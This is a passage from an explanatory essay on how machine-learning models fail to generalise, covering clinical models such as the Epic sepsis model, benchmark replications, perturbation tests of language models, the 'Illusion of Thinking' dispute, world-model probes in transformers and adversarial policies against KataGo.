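A model can also do badly at a new hospital without having learned a shortcut. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that monitors patients' electronic records and warns staff of the risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that an independent evaluation by Wong and colleagues in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63, lower than earlier reports had suggested. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

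A result like this can partly come from how common the disease is. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an alarm catches 33% of patients with sepsis and goes off wrongly for 18% of the others. On a ward where 7% of patients have sepsis, 12% of alarms are right. On a ward where 20% have it, 31% are right. The model is equally good at telling patients with sepsis from those without on both wards, so its AUC would be the same. Prevalence could therefore explain many false alarms, but it could not by itself explain an AUC of 0.63.

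*Transforming sepsis management* (2025) lists several things that can change an AUC as well:

- Hospitals and researchers define sepsis differently, and a model that predicts one definition may miss cases under another.
- Studies use different time windows before the onset of sepsis. A warning is easier to give when the patient is already visibly ill.
- Patients, medical practice and the quality of the records vary between hospitals.

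The score also depends on whether a researcher counts every prediction the model makes during a patient's stay or only the highest one, which might come after doctors have already begun treatment. All of these causes can lower a score even if the model hasn't learned the wrong feature, so a low score at a new hospital is a reason to look for a shortcut but doesn't prove that one exists. The COVID-19 study needed edited images and relabelled data to show that there was one.

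Published AUCs for the first Epic model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested its replacement, version 2, on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement on 0.63, though some of it may come from different patients and scoring rules. Performance still varied considerably between institutions. The study also reports low positive predictive value and a heavy burden of alerts, so most alarms were apparently still false.

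### Collecting the same test twice

These hospitals differed in ways a doctor could name, but scores can also fall when researchers try to keep everything the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set, ImageNet-V2. Overuse of the old test set was probably not the main reason, since models that did better on it generally also did better on the new one.

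Repeating the procedure used to collect a test set can produce harder pictures because one of its steps is a noisy measurement. Online workers vote on whether each candidate picture matches its label, and the collectors use the votes to select pictures. Suppose each worker has a 90% chance of approving a clear picture and a 60% chance of approving an ambiguous one, and that the original and new collections both accept pictures with exactly eight approvals out of ten. A clear picture then has a 19% chance of being accepted, and an ambiguous one has a 12% chance.

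Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 70% of the original candidates were clear but only 30% of the new ones were. Then 79% of the accepted pictures will be clear in the first test set and 41% in the second. A classifier that gets 85% of clear pictures and 55% of ambiguous ones right will score 79% on the first set and 67% on the second. The rule and the votes were the same for both sets, but the votes were weaker evidence that a picture was clear in the second set because fewer of its candidates were clear. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) estimated that correcting for this effect reduces an 11.7-point drop on ImageNet-V2 to about 3.6 points, so most of the drop came from an unintended difference in the pictures.

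ObjectNet is a test set of photographs that deliberately show familiar objects against varied backgrounds, at different rotations and from different viewpoints. ResNet-50 averaged 25.9% on ObjectNet, compared with 75.9% on ImageNet. A larger network, pretrained on a much bigger collection, scored 52.0% on ObjectNet and 86.2% on ImageNet. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because ObjectNet shares only 113 categories with ImageNet and the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000. Even so, the gap shrank from 50 points to 34 with the larger network. These results are from 2020 and aren't estimates for current models.

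### Tuned models in 2025 and 2026

Most developers now start from a large general model and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on examples of their own task. The general model was trained on a much wider range of inputs, which ought to help, but fine-tuning can still make it rely on features that only work on the tuning data.

In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned MedGemma, a medical model that takes images and text, to name the findings in chest X-rays. They first trained it to imitate 2,000 examples of written reasoning from a larger model, then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 further X-rays, rewarding it for matching the correct findings. The F1 scores below combine how many of the findings the model catches with how often the findings it reports are correct, averaged over the types of finding. The two test sets are CheXpert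 and NIH. Neither comes from the hospital that supplied the training images, but only CheXpert uses the same labelling scheme as the training data.

| MedGemma | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.362 | 0.243 |
| After imitation | 0.282 | 0.299 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.346 | 0.243 |

Reinforcement learning raised the CheXpert score by 23% and lowered the NIH score by 19%. Berger and colleagues suggest that the reward trained the model to match CheXpert's way of labelling X-rays. If so, some of the drop on NIH comes from differences in how the two datasets are labelled, not from a failure to detect disease.

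The final model scored slightly worse than the original on CheXpert and the same on NIH, so reinforcement learning mostly undid the effects of the imitation stage. The evidence is also limited, since the test sets had only 518 and 488 X-rays and the scores were published without margins of error.

The paper also cites NVIDIA's NV-Reason, which scored 0.755 on CheXpert and 0.297 on NIH, as a parallel failure. But NVIDIA started from a Qwen2.5 model, and the untuned Qwen2.5 in the same comparison scored 0.228 on CheXpert and 0.062 on NIH. NVIDIA's training seems to have improved results on both tests, though much more on CheXpert.

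Robotics developers increasingly use models to judge from a recording whether a robot completed its task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 such recordings from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model labels correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Five of the models were specialists fine-tuned to detect robot failures.

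| Specialist | Its score | Score of the model it started from |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five scored below their base models, although Guardian and FailSense nearly tied with theirs. Guardian's average combines two opposite results. Tuning raised its scores on the two sources its own developers had created, from 0.578 and 0.560 to 0.742 and 0.850, but lowered its average on the other eleven from 0.639 to 0.596.

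The other specialists fit this pattern less well. RoboReward only equalled its base model on its home source, and RoboFAC did worse than its base model even on its own home source, scoring 0.533 against 0.683 on 60 recordings. RoboFAC labelled all 30 failures correctly, but it also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its developers had reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which 79.7% of the recordings were failures. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that answering "failure" every time would give nearly the same score.

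Many training sets create failures by editing successful recordings or staging mistakes, so a detector may learn the shortcut of recognising traces of the editing. That shortcut may have helped Guardian on one of its home sources, where the failures were edited successes. But it can't fully explain the gap between home and new data, because the failures in Guardian's other home source happened naturally. General models also had large gaps between sources. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 over all the sources but only 0.60 on fine assembly work, where success can depend on whether two small parts are touching.

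### If the shortcut is still there in use

A shortcut may not matter if it also works where the model will be used. Suppose a bottling plant sorts returned crates by brand, using a camera that detects colour but can't read the brand name. The crates end up in the right place as long as each brand keeps its colour. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a model carries over to new data if the features it uses are still there.

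Besides being present, the feature has to predict the answer as well as it did in the test, and it has to be available before anyone knows the answer. Surgical ink fails the second condition. If the classifier is supposed to help decide which moles are suspicious, it will see them before a doctor has drawn on them. Clever Hans had the same drawback, because he relied on cues from a questioner who already knew the answer.

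The user also has to care about the same average that the test reported. Suppose Mount Sinai and NIH had both adopted the combined pneumonia model, with the same mix of patients as in the study. The shortcut would have kept working, and the pooled AUC would have stayed at about 0.93. But the AUC would have been only about 0.81 for patients at Mount Sinai and about 0.73 for those at NIH. It is reasonable to use a hospital's pneumonia rate to estimate a patient's risk, but the rate can't help a doctor tell which of two patients at that hospital is ill. Scoring each hospital separately exposes this limitation, which the pooled score hides.

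When all these conditions hold, the shortcut doesn't harm performance, and the bottling plant has no reason to pay for a better camera. Somebody still has to notice when a brand changes its crates, which is easy because the operator knows the camera relies on colour. The developers of a medical model often don't know what it relies on, and good results at a second hospital won't necessarily reveal it. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in both of their data sets. If either was correlated with COVID-19 in both data sets, a detector could pass the test on outside data without using any information from the lungs, and start to fail when a hospital changed how it took its X-rays.

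## How much do language models' scores fall when a question is changed slightly?

Testing a language model on a slightly different problem is easier than testing a pneumonia detector at another hospital, because the tester can edit the question instead of obtaining new X-rays. A perturbation test changes questions in ways that should not affect a competent solver, then compares the model's scores on the original and changed versions.

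The example here is a problem from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, minus one remark. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A tester could edit it in four ways (the remark about size is the original one, and the other edits are invented):

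| Edit | What changes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Amina picks 31 pears, then 47, then double Friday's number | 31 + 47 + 62 = 140 |
| Irrelevant clause | Five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average | 190 |
| New answer format | The known quantities, steps and total go in labelled fields | 190 |
| Different method | The total is 190 and Saturday's number is 58; how many on Friday? | (190 − 58) ÷ 3 = 44 |

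Anyone who can solve the original question should also be able to solve it with new numbers, an added remark about the kiwis' size or a form to fill in. Working backwards from the total requires a different method, so a wrong answer there may only mean that the question has become harder. When told that five of the kiwis were small, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted them and answered 185.

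### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems, so models may have been trained on its test questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of those questions into templates, with blanks for names and numbers and rules to keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions of each, for a total of 5,000 questions. They checked ten versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 25 models they tested.

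| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two further conditions added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

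When the names and numbers in the questions were changed, Gemma2-9b-it's score fell by eight points, GPT-4o's barely changed, and two models' scores rose slightly. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore overstate their results a little when they say that all models drop. Some of their figures also look like copying errors. The base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B have scores on the new questions that are identical to the decimal, although their original scores are 13 points apart. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

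Another way to check for memorisation is to write new questions. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. The worst-affected models scored about eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models scored only slightly lower. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that questions had leaked into their training data and been partly memorised.

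An eight-point drop may also be chance. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 100), or 3.4 points, so the model's underlying accuracy on questions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 94%. Generating 50 versions of each question makes the new score more precise, but not the original one. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as an exact number, and so found significant differences for most models. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the comparison involves two samples and needs a two-sample test. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions.

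They reject the assumptions, though. In their view, someone who understands a question gets every version of it right, and someone who doesn't gets every version wrong, so the score shouldn't vary between sets of versions. Gemma2-9b's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the model had an independent 79% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation would have been about 4. Its answers therefore depended partly on the names and numbers, which is a real weakness. But inconsistency doesn't necessarily lower the average, so this argument doesn't support the claim that scores fell.

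In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that lets difficulty vary by template. Eight models showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one, so some of the drops are probably real. They also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals. When they allowed for this, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant.

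Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the numbers stay within a range the models can handle. In their own check, Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its calculations right on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. At those rates, if a question takes four calculations, all four would be right 95.7% of the time on the original questions and 93.4% on the new ones. Poorer arithmetic would then explain about two points of the eight-point drop.

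Długosz and colleagues also tested the eight affected models with four other prompts, two in ordinary language and two that asked for computer code. Five of the eight showed no significant change with any of these prompts. Some of this is expected, because models picked for their significant results will usually show smaller changes on a second test. Still, it is hard to maintain that these five models can't do the reasoning if rewording the worked examples in the prompt makes the drop too small to detect.

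### An irrelevant remark

In the last column of the table, however, the drops are far larger than sampling error could produce, at 32 points for GPT-4o and 63 for Phi-3-mini. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced these with eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant remark. This should have made it obvious which quantities mattered, but the models they had focused on did no better. A few weaker models improved a lot, and nobody has explained why.

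One objection is that a solver might sensibly assume the added remark matters, since people don't usually mention things for no reason. This objection is stronger for some questions than for others. One published example asks how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39, and plenty of people might do the same, since the "if" makes the donation sound like part of the calculation. In another example, Liam has to pay for school supplies now, and the question adds that prices were 10% cheaper last year. o1-preview took 10% off today's prices, which no reading of the question supports.

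An informal replication in March 2026 tried to separate the two kinds of remark. Apple had not released its irrelevant-clause questions, so the replication used 945 new ones written by an AI model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops like the original ones. A second AI model then removed every question with a remark that a reasonable solver might take into account, which left 117. On those, the drops were no more than about two points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

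This suggests that ambiguity explains much of the effect in these models, but the screening is a weak point. If one AI model classifies a remark as irrelevant, other models are likely to ignore it too, so the filter may have removed the questions on which models and people differ. Two AI screeners also kept very different shares of the questions, 12% and 36%. Showing the questions to people would be an inexpensive way to settle which remarks are misleading.

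### When the edit makes the question harder

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added conditions that do matter. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The longer version cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill above $10. The same call now costs

0.75 × (10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30) = $18

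Gemma2-9b-it's score fell by about half on longer questions like this. But a child who could do the shorter version might also fail the longer one, so the drop is weak evidence of whether the model's success on the shorter questions was genuine. The strongest model in the test, o1-preview, got 94% of the longer questions right.

Kaixuan Huang and colleagues designed MATH-Perturb, published in 2025, to separate the two effects. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and edited each one in two ways. After one edit the original solution method still worked, while the other changed just as little of the text but made that method fail, as in the kiwi problem that has to be solved backwards. On the second kind, o1-mini lost 16.5 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9.

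Some of that loss must be due to difficulty, because the edited problems often need more advanced mathematics. But Huang and colleagues also found models applying the original method to problems where it no longer worked. Difficulty alone would produce more varied errors, so this pattern suggests that the models matched the edited problems to familiar ones without accounting for the changes.

Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions of the kind used in medical exams and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which clinicians confirmed that this was now the right answer. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell by about 38 percentage points, and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by about 9. Nine points on 68 questions is about six answers, so DeepSeek-R1's drop is uncertain, but Llama's is much too large to be chance.

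The edited questions require roughly the same medical knowledge, but they change the task. A candidate can often answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by picking the most plausible option. When the correct option is removed, the candidate has to be confident enough to reject every option listed. Doctors would presumably lose some marks too, and without their scores on the same edited questions, we can't tell how much of the 38-point drop is specific to the model. The result does weaken the case for treating a high exam score as evidence that a model can tell when all the suggested diagnoses are wrong. That ability matters in a clinic, where patients don't come with a list of possible diagnoses.

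### The same problem in a different format

Changing only the answer format avoids most of these difficulties, since the problem and its solution stay the same. Software often needs a model's output in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave several models 100 hard competition problems. The models were asked to answer either after free step-by-step working or in JSON, with fields for the known values, the approach, the steps and the result. Because the JSON instructions were much longer, Fan added a third condition that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

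| Model | Free working | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The two Claude models score about equally when they can write out their working freely, so a buyer who tested only that might well choose the cheaper one. When they have to answer in JSON, they are 36 points apart. Eight points of Haiku's loss come with the longer instructions and the other 28 with the format itself. On the school problems of GSM8K, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points, so Haiku could probably answer problems like those in JSON without trouble.

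Much of Haiku's loss occurred because its responses hit the length limit before reaching the answer. A truncated answer is still useless to the user, but the remedy is to raise the limit, and the loss is little evidence of weakness in mathematics. GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence of a real effect, because it still lost 28 points with four times the length limit and no truncated responses. When Fan let the models reason freely and then convert the result to JSON, Haiku's score recovered to 82%.

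Fan argues that a model with spare capacity can reason and format at the same time, while one near its limit can't. But Fan defines capability by the score on free working, where Sonnet and Haiku are the same, so Fan is inferring Haiku's lack of spare capacity from the drop it is supposed to explain. The practical finding doesn't depend on this theory, though it comes from one author and 100 problems. Fan also reports that the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a mathematics competition when answering in JSON, a difference of only seven answers out of 133.

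### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Length limits were also at the centre of the best-known argument about these tests. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
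- Checker Jumping: swap the red and blue pieces in a row by sliding and jumping.
- River Crossing: ferry pairs of people across a river in a small boat, without leaving anyone with someone else's partner unless their own is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead, and beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write out less reasoning, although they had space left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The Apple researchers concluded that the models have a basic limit in their reasoning, and many commentators claimed that the models couldn't reason at all.

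Within days Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. The reply made three points. A full solution for a large Tower of Hanoi doesn't fit into the permitted output, and some models had written that they were stopping for that reason. Some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution, but models had scored zero for not solving them. Models could also handle 15 disks when asked to write a short program that prints the moves rather than to list the moves themselves. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but its main points can be checked independently.

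A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models could write up to about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Assuming ten tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. Solutions for 15 or 20 disks therefore wouldn't fit, so failing at those sizes shows nothing about reasoning. But accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks, where the 1,023 moves need only about 10,000 tokens. Working also uses tokens, so the limit might have mattered a little before 13 disks, but it can't easily explain the whole collapse.

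The objection about River Crossing is correct. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so those versions should not have been in the test. But it doesn't explain why one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had already failed with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves. The Apple researchers suggested that examples with more than two pairs are rare on the internet, so the model may not have seen many. If they are right, this failure is a better example of the narrow-task illusion than the collapse on large puzzles.

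When asked for a program, the models showed that they knew a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, though such a program is a standard textbook exercise. Making the thousand or so moves that ten disks require without a mistake is a different task. Few people could do it either, although nobody in the dispute had measured how many, so ten disks are probably just harder than five.

Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles for their paper *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which made output length much less of a constraint, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that can be solved, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. However, puzzles with that many pairs require a boat that holds at least four people, and with such a boat, repeating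 one simple routine gets everyone across. The large puzzles may well have been easier than the one with three pairs.

So the reported collapse was partly an artefact of the test, but it also reflected a real difficulty with long, exact sequences of moves. That difficulty matters to anyone who wants a model to carry out a procedure without tools. It doesn't support the title, though, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

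### Simple questions, answered correctly every time

The strongest models of 2026 get nearly all such school problems right, so a small drop in the average score may now matter less to a user than whether a model that answers an easy question today will answer a slightly reworded version tomorrow. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 elementary questions, some about pictures. For example, one question is how many of the mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the strictest score counts a family only if the model succeeds consistently across variants and repeated runs.

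The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, and given several tries, they solved every family. Their strict scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. At least one of the smaller, faster models fell to a strict score of 18.6%, although it too could solve nearly every family given several tries.

Much of the fall from 97% to 86% comes from counting the same few errors more strictly. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets four attempts in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. People who occasionally miscount mugs would also do worse on such a score. The strict score is still the relevant one for a company that plans to run a model thousands of times with nobody checking. Repeated runs matter even more for systems that carry out whole jobs.

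Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text. A model that is reliable on written questions may therefore be a poor choice for reading signs or counting objects, even when the question looks simple to a person.

The scores don't measure how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues didn't pick the questions at random. They started each family from a question that at least one of five current models had got wrong in four attempts, and that people would be surprised to see a leading model fail. One of the five was a small, fast model that may have made many of the errors, so the test is probably less severe for the strongest models than this selection method suggests. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*,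 leading models improved significantly on the test over the preceding six months. Google is now inviting the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong. If it adds those to the test, a later model could score lower than today's models and still be more reliable.

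## Can a model give right answers without having learned the rule?

Nobody can write down the complete rule that a model should have learned for school problems or X-rays, so people can always argue about whether a test was fair. Some researchers avoid this by training a model on data from a small world whose rules they know completely, then checking its behaviour against those rules.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

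A street map is a rule of this kind, because it fixes which turns are possible at each intersection and where each turn leads. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a model could learn the map of Manhattan from directions alone. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them over a map of 4,580 intersections. Each training example listed a start, a destination, a series of compass directions and a marker for the end of the ride. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the next item. There were three versions of the training data:

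- Shortest paths: 2.9 million routes.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million routes, each the shortest after random changes to the street lengths, much as traffic might cause.
- Random walks: 91 million routes that wander.

The test used start and destination pairs that were not in the training data. All three models gave valid routes at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal.

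Legal turns are weak evidence of a map, though. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board. Similarly, many Manhattan intersections allow the same turns.

Their own tests therefore look several turns ahead. They define the taxi's state as its current intersection and its destination, which together determine every legal way to continue. The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same state. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model should accept the same continuations for both. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different states, where some continuations are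 legal after only one of them. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

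The researchers also drew the map that a model's directions implied, using its routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their drawing program kept the intersections in place and added a false street only when it couldn't fit a route to the real streets. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. Those routes gave a map much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional slips.

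Finally, they introduced detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
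| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, roughly 68% of such routes would have no detour. Since 69% of the model's routes were valid, a single detour seems to have been enough to make most affected routes invalid.

The strange map printed in the paper comes from the random-walk model, which handled occasional detours well, and not from a model that collapsed. The other two models' maps were also incoherent.

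### Was the map missing, or hard to use?

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree that the random-walk model lacks a map. They averaged the model's internal activity at each intersection, then used these averages to identify the taxi's location on new rides, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. They also edited the activity mid-ride to indicate a different intersection. The model's next turn then usually suited the new position, which shows that the model uses this information to choose its turns.

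They attribute the errors to the network storing thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. The signal was weakest at least 60 moves into a ride with the destination still at least 20 moves away. Such positions made up only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides, but 5.4% of those in the test used to reconstruct the map.

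When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These improvements are only partial, but together with the edits they make it hard to argue that this model has no coherent map. Neither right nor wrong answers are enough to prove whether a model has learned the rule.

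The original conclusion is better supported for the other two models. The same method reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one. Vafa and colleagues had recovered the taxi's position from both models more than 90% of the time, but they averaged over rides, which may have given busy intersections more weight.

Which explanation is right makes no difference to a passenger who ends up on the wrong street, but it might matter to a developer, because the second suggests fixing the problem by training the random-walk model on more long rides.

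### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler used ellipses to predict the positions of planets decades before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even a crude method could score well because planets move little between observations, but the model's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

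Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force, then had a program search for a short formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that looked up the most similar known cases, using the true masses and positions, led to Newton's law all five times.

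That comparison favours the simple method, because the transformer had to infer the masses from the orbits, and a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. A test on our solar system avoids this problem because the researchers rescaled the forces separately for each planet, so the masses cancelled out and only distance and direction mattered. Even when given 1% of the true forces, the transformer predicted the rest poorly.

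Like Kepler, the transformer could predict positions without using forces. The result shows that its success with positions was a poor guide to how well it would learn a closely related quantity. This is a weaker claim than saying it had learned false physics.

In a similar experiment with the board game Othello, models trained to predict moves apparently learned only as much about the board as that task required. When they then had to reconstruct the board, their versions often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. This partial knowledge still helped with judging which colour had more pieces. A transformer trained on moves first was 95.6% accurate, against 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

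### Stories about what other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and believe. "Where does Anna think her keys are?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Ben think Anna thinks her keys are?" is a second-order question. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tried to teach this ability to Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. They trained it with reinforcement learning on every combination of three collections of stories and conversations.

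Training on each collection raised the model's score on new questions of the same kind. With FANToM, accuracy rose from 27% to 91.5%. But on OpenToM, which was kept out of training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the untrained model scored 59.2%. With about 600 questions, a gain of two or three points could easily be chance. The improvement on FANToM didn't even carry over to another kind of question about the same conversations. When asked to list which characters knew a fact or could answer a question, the model trained on FANToM scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43%.

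The scores on HiToM, which generates its stories from templates, are stranger. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each number of nested beliefs.

| Training | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| Orders 1 to 3 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| Order 4 only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

The model trained on the first three orders did best on the fourth, which it had never practised, scoring 94.2%. But it got more than a quarter of the first-order questions wrong, even though somebody who can follow four nested beliefs can also follow one. A test with only fourth-order questions would have made it look excellent at generalising to a harder task. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it exploited patterns in the templates that help more with higher-order questions. This is the most likely explanation, although they didn't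 identify the patterns. The study covers only one small model, with 900 training examples from each collection, so a larger model or more varied stories might give better results.

### Superhuman at Go, beaten by a weak player

The Go program KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Although this opponent loses to amateurs, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

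It wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the trick works on several other Go programs. People can easily defend against it, so KataGo's losses show a gap in its grasp of the game, not just an unusually hard position.

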